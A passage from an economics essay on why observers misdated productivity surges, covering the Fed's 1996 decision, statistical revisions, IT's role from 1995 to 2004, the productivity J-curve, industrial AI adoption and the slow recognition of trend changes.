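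The outcome favoured those who had waited. Fortune (2026) reports that the economy grew by more than 4 percent in every year from 1997 to 2000 and that unemployment fell to 3.8 percent in April 2000. Core inflation, which excludes food and energy, fell gradually through 1996 and 1997.

But the decision mattered less than its reputation suggests. The committee raised the rate by a quarter of a point only six months later, in March 1997. Because inflation was falling, the inflation-adjusted rate rose to around 3 percent that year, about as high as its peak during the 1994–95 tightening. Policy was fairly tight for most of the boom, so low interest rates explain little of it.

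### How the committee came round

The rest of the committee and its staff took years to accept that the trend had changed. At each meeting the staff presented an estimate of trend growth in labour productivity, and the transcripts show how that estimate changed.

| Meeting | Staff estimate of trend growth, percent a year |
|---|---|
| February 1997 | 0.9, cut from 1.1 |
| May 1997 | 1.2 |
| May 1998 | 1.5 |
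| March 1999 | 1.9 |
| June 1999 | 2.25 |
| February 2000 | 3.0 |
| August 2000 | 3.5 |
| December 2001 | About 2 for 2001 and 1.5 for 2002 |

The February 1997 cut came just after the staff had estimated growth of 2.5 percent for the latest quarter, which they regarded as a temporary spurt. Greenspan replied that everyone knew the official productivity data were wrong. According to Anderson and Kliesen, 1998 was the pivotal year because the published figures had by then begun to support his view.

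The staff had reason to be cautious. In 1992 they told the committee that many people had mistaken the usual rebound in output per hour after the recession of the early 1980s for a higher trend.

Once the members were convinced, they worried that faster productivity growth could cause the inflation it was supposed to prevent. In June 1998 Greenspan described how it raised expected profits and therefore share prices, which made households richer and readier to spend. Firms were also buying more equipment, so demand could grow before the extra supply arrived. The committee raised interest rates from mid-1999 partly for this reason. In 2026 Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Federal Reserve Bank, made a similar distinction, which Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026) summarises as one between a surprise boom, as in 1995, and a boom that everybody expects,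 as in 1999.

The staff's August 2000 estimate of 3.5 percent was probably too high. The economy was about to slow, and in 2001 the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the national accounts, revised away some of the growth behind the estimate. The revision lowered measured productivity growth over the previous three years by more than three-quarters of a percentage point a year. The recession that began in March 2001 provided better evidence of a lasting improvement, because output per hour rose, whereas it usually falls in recessions.

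### How the record moved

Anyone who looked up productivity growth in late 1996 would have seen the opposite of what the current figures show.

| Period | Early figure, percent a year | Later figure, percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| Year to the third quarter of 1995 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Year to the third quarter of 1996 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| 1996 | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| Average for 1989–1995 | 0.89 (in September 1996) | 1.40 (in February 2000); 1.51 (in June 2026) |

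The figures for the years to the third quarter come from the St. Louis Fed. Those for 1996 as a whole come from Kishor's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?*, which takes them from a 2008 article by Dale Jorgenson, Mun Ho and Kevin Stiroh. The averages come from the FRED Blog's *Productivity growth, as seen in 1996* (2026).

Productivity growth nearly stopped in 1996 according to the early figures, but sped up according to the revised ones. The revised figures show an acceleration because statisticians raised growth for 1996 by 1.9 points and the 1989–1995 average by only 0.6. The 1989–1995 revision supports Greenspan's claim that the official data were too low, but it is not evidence of an acceleration, because it raised growth in the years before the boom.

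Anderson and Kliesen (2005), in *Productivity Measurement and Monetary Policymaking During the 1990s*, found that most of the revisions came from the measurement of output rather than hours worked. They emphasise two changes in method.

In 1996 the Bureau of Economic Analysis stopped valuing output at the prices of a single base year. With fixed prices, a product that becomes much cheaper counts for too much in later years. Suppose a country makes 100 loaves at $1 each and 10 computers at $10, and the next year makes 100 loaves at $1 and 20 computers at $5. At the first year's prices, output rises by 50 percent, from $200 to $300. At the second year's prices, it rises by 33 percent, from $150 to $200. The new method, called chain weighting, takes the geometric mean of the two growth rates, here 41 percent, and repeats the calculation for each pair of consecutive years. The change tended to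 lower measured growth in years when computer output was rising fast.

The other change came in 1999, when the bureau began to count software as investment. Until then it had treated software a firm bought as used up in production, like paper or electricity, and subtracted its cost from the firm's output. Suppose firms produce $1,000 of goods and buy $50 of software. Under the old rule they add $950 of value and the software makers add $50, so total output is $1,000. Under the new rule the $50 is no longer subtracted, so total output is $1,050. If goods grow 2 percent the next year, to $1,020, and software grows 20 percent, to $60, total output grows 2 percent under the old rule and nearly 2.9 percent under the new one. Hours worked are the same either way, so measured productivity growth rises too.

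This change made the most difference in service industries. A 1999 article that predated the revision found that services contributed nothing to growth in total factor productivity. Using the revised accounts, Bureau of Labor Statistics researchers found that industries outside manufacturing contributed 0.5 percentage points a year from 1990 to 1995 and 0.6 from 1995 to 1999. In December 1995 Greenspan had complained that the statistics did not count various kinds of business spending as investment. He was right about the general problem, though the accounts still leave out his example, staff training.

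Part of the revision came from a new definition of output rather than the correction of an error. Someone who said in 1996 that productivity was growing slowly was right about the figures then available and about output as the government then defined it.

Measuring prices remains a weak point. To find the growth of real output, statisticians divide the money that firms take in by a price index. If a haircut or a legal service improves and its price goes up, statisticians who miss the improvement will count the increase as inflation instead of output. They adjust computer prices for quality in great detail, but have few ways to do the same for services. The later figures may therefore understate growth in services and overstate it in high-tech goods.

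### What drove the surge of 1995 to 2004

Economists now generally date the acceleration in productivity growth to about 1995 and its end to about 2004. Oliner and Sichel, with David Byrne, estimated in 2013 that output per hour grew about 1.6 percent a year from 1974 to 1995, 3.1 percent from 1995 to 2004, and 1.6 percent from 2004 to 2012. John Fernald, an economist at the San Francisco Federal Reserve Bank, found in 2015 that the slowdown came before the financial crisis of 2008 and was mainly in industries that made information technology or used it heavily. This suggests that the gains from reorganising around computers had been largely a one-time improvement.

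Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh split growth in output per hour into its sources in their 2008 article, in percentage points a year.

| Source | 1973–1995 | 1995–2000 | 2000–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More information technology per hour worked | 0.40 | 1.01 | 0.58 |
| Total factor productivity in making information technology | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| More of other kinds of capital per hour worked | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
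| More experienced and better-educated workers | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Total factor productivity in the rest of the economy | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Growth in output per hour | 1.49 | 2.70 | 2.50 |

Growth rose by 1.21 percentage points between the first two periods. Firms' greater use of computers, software and communications equipment accounted for about half of that, and more efficient production of these goods for a little over a quarter. Most of the rest came from total factor productivity in other industries. After 2000 information technology contributed much less, but growth stayed fast because other sources made up most of the difference.

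Oliner and Sichel's first estimate, published in 2000, was similar. They credited the use and production of information technology with about two-thirds of the one-percentage-point rise in productivity growth between the first and second halves of the 1990s.

The share for production is less certain than it looks. Economists cannot observe total factor productivity in chip factories directly, so they infer it from how quickly chip prices fall compared with other prices. Measured chip prices began to fall faster in early 1997, but around then the Bureau of Labor Statistics started collecting prices from catalogues and trade publications as well as from manufacturers. Some of the apparent acceleration in chip-making productivity may therefore come from the new price sources.

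None of these studies has a separate category for the internet. A router counts as communications equipment and a company's website as software. If a firm uses the network to cut its stocks of spare parts, the saving appears in total factor productivity, mixed with other improvements. The benefit of a free search that saves someone a trip to the library is mostly not counted. The internet also gave people a reason to buy computers, but nobody knows how many they would have bought without it.

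The internet is unlikely to have started the productivity surge of the mid-1990s, though it may have added to it later. Few firms did much business online in 1995 and 1996, when growth sped up. Some of the best-known gains of the decade came from systems that did not depend on the public internet, such as Wal-Mart's tracking of sales and deliveries, which it had begun to run over its own satellite network in the 1980s. After 2004, productivity growth slowed even though internet use kept rising. In 2001 Alice Rivlin, who had sat on the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee in 1996, and Robert Litan estimated from industry studies that the internet might add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next five years. This was a forecast of what firms could save, and nobody has been able to test it cleanly.

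| Measure | Defensible date for the internet |
|---|---|
| Invention | 1969 for the first network; 1989–1991 for the web |
| First sale | About 1989–1990, when companies began selling access to the public |
| Take-off of adoption | 1993–1995 |
| Half-way adoption | About 2000, among American adults |
| Effect on productivity | 1995–2004 for information technology as a whole; no separate date for the internet |

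### Which camps were right

The enthusiasts were right about the boom at the time but overestimated how long it would last. The doubters were mostly wrong about the internet's spread, but some better judged how soon the gains would fade.

| Who and when | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Greenspan, 1993 | The pickup in productivity is probably real | Tentative dating; an early call by about two years |
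| Stoll, 1995 | Online business is tiny | Dating of adoption; right |
| Stoll, 1995 | Online services will not replace newspapers or shops | Forecast; largely wrong |
| Greenspan, 1995 | A rare technological change is under way and the data miss it | Dating of productivity; right |
| *Business Week*, 1996 | The new economy has arrived | Right for productivity, before the published figures showed it |
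| Schwartz and Leyden, 1997 | The boom will last until 2020 | Forecast; wrong for productivity after 2004 |
| Krugman, 1998 | By 2005 the internet will have mattered no more than the fax | Forecast; wrong on adoption, and probably too low on productivity |
| Gordon, 2000 | Productivity has not accelerated in most of the economy | Dating; a late call by the revised figures |

Of those who recognised the boom late, Gordon is the most instructive, because he applied careful methods to the best figures available. As the data changed, he raised his estimate of trend growth from 1.85 percent in 1999 to 2.25 in 2000 and 2.5 in 2003. His broader claim, that the new technology would not match electricity and the other great inventions, looks stronger now than it did in 2003, because the surge lasted about nine years, while the one he credits to the great inventions lasted for decades.

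The stock market does not fit in the table because share prices reflect expected company profits, not national productivity. In June 1998 Greenspan told the committee that analysts expected profits to grow by 13 or 14 percent a year over five years, which would have nearly doubled them. Profits per share for companies in the S&P 500 were lower in 2001 than in 1998. Investors were right that the technology mattered but overpaid for shares, partly because competition passed many of the gains on to customers.

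### Did Greenspan have evidence or luck?

Greenspan had good evidence that the official productivity figures were wrong. They showed productivity falling across much of the service sector, which was hard to believe, and low productivity growth did not fit with high profits and steady prices. Kliesen has also shown that Federal Reserve staff forecasts modestly but repeatedly overpredicted inflation in 1994 and 1995, so the Fed's policy committee had signs of a change before 1996.

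Greenspan's evidence that productivity growth had sped up was weaker, and similar evidence had misled his predecessors. In 1984 Paul Volcker and Frank Morris, president of the Boston Federal Reserve Bank, pointed out that nearly all of a boom in business equipment was in electronics, and they expected large gains in productivity. Other members told stories of firms doing remarkable things, and one governor complained for years about the service figures. The staff held their estimate at about 1.25 percent. Figures available in 2010 put growth in the 1980s at 1.4 percent a year, so the staff had been right. Greenspan also suspected a speed-up too soon, in 1992 and 1993. Even after revisions, average growth for 1989–1995 is only 1.51 percent.

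Low inflation had other possible causes. The dollar was rising, which made imports cheaper, and the cost of workers' benefits was growing slowly. Greenspan emphasised workers' fear of losing their jobs, then dropped that explanation in 1999, when unemployment had fallen further and pay growth had still not picked up.

The decision to hold interest rates in 1996 did not depend on Greenspan being right about productivity. The members who wanted to wait argued that any rise in inflation would probably be small and gradual, and that they could correct it later without much harm. That was a reasonable case for waiting a few months. Greenspan's belief that the economy had changed was a well-argued guess, and he was lucky that the acceleration came when it did. Published data that clearly supported him did not appear until the middle of 1998.

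## Why did informed observers get the dates wrong?

Many people who misjudged these technologies knew them well. Herbert Simon helped found artificial intelligence research, and the committee that warned President Johnson about cybernation in 1964 had its productivity figures roughly right. Noisy data misled some observers, but economists have proposed other causes that recur from one technology to the next. Some lead people to announce a change too early, and others lead them to miss one that is under way.

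### Technological presbyopia

David used "presbyopia", the loss of near vision with age, to describe people who see a technology's distant future clearly but not the obstacles and blind alleys on the way there. His main example was early twentieth-century electrical engineers' views on factories. In his account, observers watch the part of a technology that is changing fastest, so they don't notice how little of the economy has changed. This was true of visitors who admired the dynamos in Paris in 1900.

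This mainly leads people to forecast the right event too early, when they take a few working examples for the general state of affairs. It can also lead to forecasts that are too late, when the benefits don't arrive on schedule. Someone who expected computers to transform offices by 1980 and saw no sign of it in 1987 might decide that the machines were useless, although only the schedule was wrong. David thought this kind of cynicism was the other side of presbyopia.

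The cases so far support the first half of this argument better than the second. Simon and Newell's chess forecast fits the first half well, since a computer did become world champion but took four times as long as they expected. F. B. Duncan is an exception, because in 1904 he named the main obstacle to motor-driven machine tools as well as the goal. The swing to dismissal is harder to find. *Time* announced the information revolution in 1983, but the doubts published in 1987 came from different people, Roach and Solow. Perhaps nobody changed their mind and the public began listening to someone else.

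To test for presbyopia, a historian would need forecasts in which the same people predicted both the end state and when it would arrive. If presbyopia explains their errors, they should be right about the end state but expect it too early, even in private letters and even if they had nothing to sell. People who were also wrong about the end state, as Wiener was about mass unemployment, had misunderstood more than the timing.

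### Replacing a factory that still works

The obstacles David had in mind were mostly complementary investments. He listed new plant and equipment, skills, forms of organisation, kinds of legal property, regulations, habits of mind and even tastes. He built on the economists Christopher Freeman and Carlota Perez, who argued in 1986 that society makes these adjustments slowly and at a cost. David thought they usually took decades, and that in the meantime firms would waste money on methods that failed.

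Some of the delay arose because keeping an old steam factory could cost less than replacing it with an electric one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an existing steam factory costs $90,000 a year to run. An electric factory with the same output would cost $70,000 a year to run, plus $25,000 a year to pay for the building and machines, or $95,000 in all. A new steam factory would cost $90,000 to run and $20,000 to pay for, or $110,000. Someone building a new factory would choose electricity. But the owner of the existing steam factory would save $5,000 a year by keeping it, since the money spent building it can't be recovered. That owner would switch when the old plant wore out, or when cheaper electricity cut the electric factory's running costs by more than $5,000 a year. David and Wright give this as the main reason American factories were slow to electrify before the 1920s.

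The other source of delay is that the changes bring their full benefit only when made together. An owner who replaced the steam engine with a motor but kept the old layout would see little benefit and might reasonably conclude that electricity was overrated. Observers were therefore likely to expect the change too soon if they judged from the best new plants, and to miss it if they judged from their own half-converted plant.

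If old plant caused the delay, places with less of it should have moved faster, and Japan is the best evidence that they did. Its many small weaving workshops had never found steam worthwhile, because a steam engine was a large fixed cost for a small firm. With small electric motors, they could go straight from hand looms to power looms. Small match factories also survived competition from large companies in the 1920s by buying German machines that small motors could drive. David and Wright cite the economic historian Ryoshin Minami, who found that by 1930 Japan had gone further than the United States in changing to electric power, although it had borrowed all the technology.

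Britain is weaker evidence that old plant delayed electrification. It had plenty of old steam plant, yet its factories caught up quickly once Parliament set up the Central Electricity Board in 1926 and the board built most of the national grid between 1929 and 1933. By the end of the 1930s, British factories used electric power about as widely as American ones. David and Wright argue that a follower can adopt a finished technology without repeating the pioneer's mistakes. Alternatively, cheap electricity may have mattered more than old buildings.

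The productivity figures are also inconclusive. By Minami's estimates, total factor productivity in Japanese manufacturing grew by 4.3 percent a year in the 1920s, about twice as fast as in the decades before and after, but in an older set of estimates it grew more slowly in the 1920s than before or after. In Britain the rate rose from 0.6 percent a year before the First World War to 1.9 percent between 1924 and 1937, far below the American rate of the 1920s. David and Wright suspect that the workforce partly explains the difference. American employers had long experience of paying high wages, and they could hire high-school graduates who learned new routines easily. If so, two countries with the same motors can get quite different results, which makes dates hard to predict from the technology alone.

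### The productivity J-curve

While firms make these changes, the statistics may misstate what is happening. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) model this in *The Productivity J-Curve*, starting from the fact that much complementary investment is intangible and that national accounts measure it poorly. When a firm buys a machine, statisticians record an investment, but when it pays its own staff to work out a better way of using the machine, statisticians usually record only the wages.

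Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit of goods a year. In the second year, 5 of them redesign the firm's processes instead. In the third year they go back to making goods, and the better processes let the firm make 103 units.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers making goods | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| Workers redesigning processes | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Goods made | 100 | 95 | 103 |
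| Redesign work, valued at what it cost | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Output as the statistics count it | 100 | 95 | 103 |
| Output with the redesign included | 100 | 100 | 103 |

Measured output per worker falls by 5 percent in the second year and then rises by 8.4 percent. If statisticians counted the redesign as an investment, they would see no change in the second year and then growth of 3 percent. The measured figures therefore understate the firm's growth at first and overstate it afterward.

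Total factor productivity also overstates the later gain, because it measures all 3 extra units as improved efficiency. The firm's new way of working is now worth 5 units, but it does not appear among the firm's assets. If assets like this normally return 20 percent a year, 1 of the 3 extra units is the return on that investment, and only 2 are a real improvement in efficiency.

An observer in the second year would tend to date the technology's arrival too late. An observer in the third year would be right that something had improved but would probably overestimate trend growth, because the return to normal staffing would also raise measured growth. If the firm kept 5 people on redesign every year, its measured output would be too low but its measured growth would be about right. The J-curve can therefore hide growth only while firms are increasing this kind of spending.

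Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted American data for the intangible investments that went with computer hardware and software, and found that total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official figures showed. That gap built up over a long time. If it took forty years, the adjustment would add less than 0.4 percentage points a year to growth. On Abramovitz and David's measure, growth in total factor productivity slowed by about 1.4 points after 1966, so an adjustment of this size would explain only about a quarter of the slowdown.

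The amount of hidden investment is also an estimate, since nobody recorded it. The stock market provides some indirect evidence. Firms that used computers heavily had market values far above the value of their physical assets, and Brynjolfsson and Shinkyu Yang took the difference to be skills, procedures and other intangibles. Share prices may also reflect optimism, so this evidence is weaker at the height of a boom. Studies that looked for the intangibles directly provide better evidence. David reports that in these studies the unusually high returns on computers mostly disappeared once researchers allowed for educated staff, training programmes and reorganisation.

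Recent work on AI in factories suggests that some of the dip is real. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the Census Bureau on surveys covering 2017 and 2021. The surveys came before chatbots were in wide use, so they mostly covered machine vision, forecasting and similar systems. A companion paper, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026), reported that 22.8 percent of plants used any AI in 2021. Plant managers' most common reasons for not using it were cost and the lack of a suitable use.

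McElheran and colleagues combined each plant's answers into an index of how much AI it used. A plant one standard deviation higher on the index (roughly the typical distance from the average) had 1.33 percent lower total factor productivity, after they adjusted for size, equipment, management, other software and much else. Better-run plants are probably more likely to adopt AI, which would hide losses, so the researchers also compared plants whose managers named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier with plants whose managers did not. This method gave a productivity loss of about 44 percent for the same difference in AI use.

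They do not think the larger figure, 44 percent, applies to every adopter. It describes marginal plants, which used AI because they happened to have the expertise, and leaves out firms that would have adopted it anyway. Even so, it is hard to believe. Plants without the barrier used only about 8 percent more AI than the others, and the method attributes the whole difference in productivity between the two groups to that difference in use. If managers who reported no shortage of expertise differed in any other way that affected output, the method would magnify the error. The 1.33 percent estimate seems a safer guide, and it has the same sign.

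Other changes in the plants help explain the dip. Their stocks of half-finished goods rose, they bought more robots, and they cut staff. Among older plants, about half of the loss in productivity was associated with a decline in structured management practices, such as regular reviews of performance and tracking of production problems. Those plants had lost practices that worked, whereas the fall in the example above came only from a gap in the accounts.

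Later results were better. Among younger plants, those one standard deviation higher on the index had about 2 percent more growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021. Among firms of all ages, heavier users increased employment by 0.8 percent over four years while the sector shrank by 1.5 percent. These comparisons include only businesses that survived, and McElheran and colleagues could not identify when adopters came out ahead.

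*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found a similar pattern among large listed companies. Firms in the early stages of adoption were 1 to 3 percent less profitable than non-adopters, and firms that used AI deeply were about 6 percent more profitable. The study did not follow the same firms over time, so the pattern may only mean that successful companies can afford to use AI more deeply. It found no link between AI adoption and revenue per employee.

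Statisticians can tell the two kinds of dip apart by counting the missing investment. The dip will shrink if it was an accounting gap and remain if output really fell because of scrapped goods, idle machines or lost know-how. Statisticians did something like this for software in the 1999 revision.

### Better goods that the price indexes miss

Economists also worry that statisticians make a simpler mistake, undercounting the improvements customers receive. The problem is worst for new products, because statisticians usually wait until a product has a large share of its market before adding it to their price indexes. By then its steepest price falls are often over. Suppose a new device costs $1,000 in its first year, $400 in its third and $300 in its fifth. If it enters the index in the third year, the statisticians record a price fall of 25 percent, when the price has fallen 70 percent since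 the first year. They therefore overestimate inflation and underestimate growth in real output.

When published figures understate growth, observers date a technology's arrival too late. Many economists were drawn to this explanation of the Solow paradox. An official commission led by the economist Michael Boskin concluded that the consumer price index overstated the rise in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points a year.

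David objected that a constant error cannot explain a slowdown. He tried assuming that prices were measured perfectly until 1966 and badly afterwards, though he called this extremely dubious. Adding 0.6 to 1.1 points a year to growth after 1966 raised it from 0.04 percent to between 0.64 and 1.14 percent, still below the 1.4 percent of the earlier period.

The economy's shift towards industries that are hard to measure, such as finance, construction and trade, could have increased the error, but it accounts for less than 12 percent of the slowdown. These industries' share of private output rose from about 50 percent in 1947–1969 to about 60 percent in 1969–1990. Their measured productivity grew about 1.4 points a year more slowly than the rest of the economy's, so the shift lowered average growth by only about 0.13 points. Robert Gordon's more detailed figures also showed productivity growth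 slowing across many industries, including some that are easy to measure.

New products are a better candidate. American supermarkets received new products about four times as fast between 1975 and 1992 as in the decade before. David calculated that if supermarkets stocked half of them, new products would have risen from about 9 percent of the goods on the shelves to 46 percent. The number of running-shoe styles on sale went from 5 to 285 between the early 1970s and the late 1990s. Computers helped firms design, track and sell this variety, so the technology may have made its own effects harder to see. The economist Jack Triplett disagreed because the number of supermarket products had grown faster between 1948 and 1972 than it did afterwards. David replied that what mattered was how quickly new goods replaced old ones. Each may be right about his own measure, but one more style of running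 shoe probably adds little value on average.

Unlike the J-curve, this error does not reverse when firms finish reorganising. It should be largest where goods change fastest, and should mostly disappear when statisticians reprice the same goods properly. Mismeasurement therefore seems to explain part of why observers dated the arrival of computers too late. Computers were also too small a share of all capital in 1987 for even perfect figures to have shown much.

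### Who gains from an early date

Some people have reasons to say that a technology has arrived. A firm that sells motors wants customers to think their competitors already have them. Investors in the firm gain if others start to expect profits soon. Reformers gain too, because a government is more likely to act on a current problem than on one that may arise in thirty years. The Ad Hoc Committee of 1964 wanted guaranteed incomes and large public works, and its case for them was stronger if a revolution was already under way.

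David quoted a joke that Nathan Myhrvold of Microsoft made in the 1990s about software that overloaded a customer's processor: "why else would you get a new one?" David took it as a sign of sincere belief in the industry that constant upgrading was good for users, not of cynicism. Audiences find it harder to discount a sincere belief that happens to suit the seller than a lie.

Incentives don't predict the errors very well in these cases, although they ought to lead people to announce a technology's arrival early. Stephen Roach was a leading doubter even though he worked for an investment bank. The motor maker Crocker-Wheeler at first promised its customers less than they gained. Alan Greenspan made his boldest claim about technology in a closed meeting and was more careful in public, which is the opposite of what a salesman would do. Thomas Watson of IBM had good reason to calm fears about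 computers, but the commission he sat on was right to play down the idea of a computer revolution.

One could test the effect of incentives by comparing what sellers and buyers said at the same time about the same plants, or what the same person said in public and in private. The claims should vary with the audience and the speaker's interests if incentives matter, but not if the cause is presbyopia. Most of the statements we have from engineers around 1900 come from sellers and satisfied customers, so incentives probably affected who spoke more than what any one speaker believed.

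### Was the technology simply not good enough yet?

A simpler explanation is that early versions of these technologies were weak or expensive, and people adopted them once they were worth having. If so, the delay is not puzzling, and observers went wrong by judging a technology by what it would later become. Steam is the strongest case, because early engines were so expensive to run.

Electricity partly fits this explanation. David himself wrote that engineers had the main components of a universal power system in place only around 1902 or 1903, and the price of power began to fall quickly after that. A factory owner who stayed with steam in 1895 may have understood the situation well.

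On computers, David conceded much to the sceptics. In the 1970s firms could buy single-purpose machines, such as word processors. General-purpose personal computers replaced them in the 1980s because they were more flexible and easier to upgrade, but that flexibility made each task harder to organise. Writing a business letter now involved choices of format, company style sheets, backups, file servers and printer repairs. Staff also took on new tasks, such as making slides, which improved the look of their work more than its quantity.

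Faster chips did not help much with this. The full cost of owning an office computer could be ten times its purchase price. If the machine cost $2,000 and everything else $18,000, halving the machine's price would cut the total by only 5 percent. Newer software also used up the extra speed. So chips, the component that improved most and was easiest for observers to track, were a poor guide to what the whole system could do for an office.

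The experience of early users who did reorganise would show whether the technology was weak or other firms were slow to adjust. Early users should have gained a lot straight away if the technology was already good enough, but little until it improved if it was weak. Crocker's manufacturers reported large gains with the motors of 1901, and Bresnahan found that mainframes had brought large gains in finance by 1972. Those results are evidence against weak technology, but they come from the uses that suited it best, and a mainframe that was excellent for a bank's accounts was of no use to a small shop.

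The age of the firms using a technology also helps to distinguish weak technology from slow adjustment. Weak technology should limit the gains of new and old firms alike, while slow adjustment should mainly hurt firms that have to give up established methods. McElheran and colleagues found that older plants accounted for much of the loss from AI, which favours slow adjustment. Nobody has comparable figures for the factories of 1900. The safest reading is probably that high prices and unfinished technology explain most of their delay until about 1905, and that serviceable old buildings explain more of it afterwards.

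David thought economists were wrong to treat mismeasurement, over-selling and slow transition as competing explanations, and he found some support for each. That makes it harder to fault any one observer. A manager in 1987 could have worked in an office with machines poorly suited to the work, colleagues still learning to use them, and output that the statistics undercounted.

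## How long does it take to recognise a change in productivity growth?

Even an observer with accurate figures and no stake in the answer needs years to notice a lasting change in productivity growth, because growth varies so much from year to year. John Williams, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, called this "the recognition problem" in a May 2026 speech, *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking* (Williams, 2026). American output per hour has grown by a little over 2 percent a year on average, but the change in a single year has ranged from a 2 percent fall to a 7 percent rise.

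Trend productivity growth was about 3 percent until the mid-1960s, about 1.5 percent in the 1970s, and nearly 3 percent again in the late 1990s. Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, found that the standard deviation of yearly growth is roughly 1.5 percentage points, about as large as these shifts. If trend growth stays at 1.5 percent, yearly growth will therefore still be 3 percent or more in about one year in six by chance.

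The typical error in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of years, from 1.5 points for one year to 0.75 for four years and 0.5 for nine. If an observer requires the new average to be two typical errors above the old trend, it takes four years to confirm a rise of 1.5 points and nine years to confirm a rise of one point. This assumes that the observer knows the year the rise began, which is usually part of what they are trying to find out.

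### A rule for changing one's mind

Edge, Laubach and Williams described how economists deal with this problem using one simple rule. Each year a forecaster compares the latest growth figure with the current estimate of the trend, and moves the estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards it:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.115 × (latest year's growth − old estimate)

The fraction 0.115 is their benchmark. Suppose a forecaster believes that trend growth is 1.5 percent, and it then rises permanently to 2.5 percent. For simplicity, suppose also that growth is exactly 2.5 percent every year, with no noise. After the first year the estimate rises by 0.115 × 1 percentage point, to about 1.62 percent. The gap is now 0.885 points, so the second year adds 0.115 × 0.885, and the estimate reaches about 1.72 percent. After n years the forecaster has recognised a share 1 − 0.885ⁿ of the change.

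The table gives the results for a lasting one-point rise, using the benchmark fraction and the two alternatives that the three economists tried. The last column shows how far the estimate would move after a single year of growth 3 points above an unchanged trend.

| Fraction | Recognised after 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | Years to recognise half | Error after one freak year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
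| 0.08 | 0.22 points | 0.34 | 0.57 | 8.3 | 0.24 |
| 0.115 | 0.31 points | 0.46 | 0.71 | 5.7 | 0.35 |
| 0.22 | 0.53 points | 0.71 | 0.92 | 2.8 | 0.66 |

A forecaster who uses the highest fraction recognises half of a real change in under three years, but a single lucky year misleads them nearly three times as much as it misleads someone using the lowest. The best fraction depends on how large the yearly noise is compared with the trend's typical yearly change. By the paper's formula, 0.115 is best if the noise is about eight times as large, the highest fraction if it is four times as large, and the lowest if it is twelve times as large.

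Nobody knows that ratio well. The benchmark comes from an estimate by James Stock and Mark Watson, based on data for total output up to 1995. Another estimate's range of uncertainty includes zero, and a ratio of zero would mean that new data never justify a change of mind. Both estimates also use revised figures. Forecasters work with first releases, which contain more errors, so they should probably change their views even more slowly.

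The rule also treats the trend as drifting a little every year. Edge and colleagues concede that lasting shifts are infrequent and offer the rule as an approximation. If the trend instead stays constant for decades and then jumps, a method designed to detect jumps could do better.

### The 1970s and the 1990s

Edge and colleagues compared the rule with what economists published at the time in the forecasts of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares them for Congress, the president's Council of Economic Advisers, and the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Every February since 1992, the survey has asked a panel how fast productivity will grow over the next ten years. The figures are annual growth rates in percent, for January or February of each year.

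| Year | Survey (mean) | Rule with 0.115 | CBO | Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 1996 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1997 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1998 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 1999 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 2000 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2001 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 2002 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 2003 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 2004 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.1 |

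Productivity growth sped up around 1995, but in early 1999 the Council's and the survey's estimates were still within 0.1 percentage points of their 1995 levels, while the CBO's had changed by half a point. A year later, all three estimates had jumped by 0.5 to 0.7 points. The rule's estimates follow the survey's closely, including the dips in 1997 and 2002.

A forecaster who moves an estimate 11.5 percent of the way toward actual growth each year would raise it by half a point only if growth were more than four points above it. Growth in 1999 was nowhere near that high. The jump in forecasts came mainly from the revised accounts of late 1999, which raised the growth figures for many past years and gave forecasters a decade of revised history to take in at once. Applied to the figures as they stood in 2004, the same rule gives an estimate that rises slowly from 1.7 percent in 1995 to 1.9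 percent in 2000.

Economists were equally slow to recognise the fall in productivity growth that began in the early 1970s. The Council put trend growth at 2.8 percent in 1970 and 1971, 2.4 percent in 1974 and 2.1 percent in 1977, and did not lower it to 1.5 percent until 1979. Academic economists did not reach a consensus that productivity growth had slowed until the late 1970s. Between 1970 and 1980, the rule's estimate fell by 1.2 percentage points and the Council's fell by 1.3.

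The match is much worse for the 1980s, which Edge and colleagues list in an appendix but do not discuss. From 1983 to 1991 the Council projected growth of 1.8 to 2.1 percent a year, while the rule gives 1.0 to 1.6. The Council looked only six to nine years ahead, so in 1983 it may have been counting on a rebound from the recession. The Council also works for the president, whose budget looks healthier if fast growth is forecast.

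### Forecasters since 2004

Kishor extended the survey's record to 2026 and compared each forecast with growth over the following ten years. These figures are medians, so they differ slightly from the means in the table above.

| Survey | Forecast for the next ten years | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1992–1998 | 1.5 percent a year, apart from a dip to 1.27 in 1997 | 2.1 to 2.7 percent |
| 2004 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
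| 2023 | 1.3 | Not yet known |
| Early 2026 | 1.8 | Not yet known |

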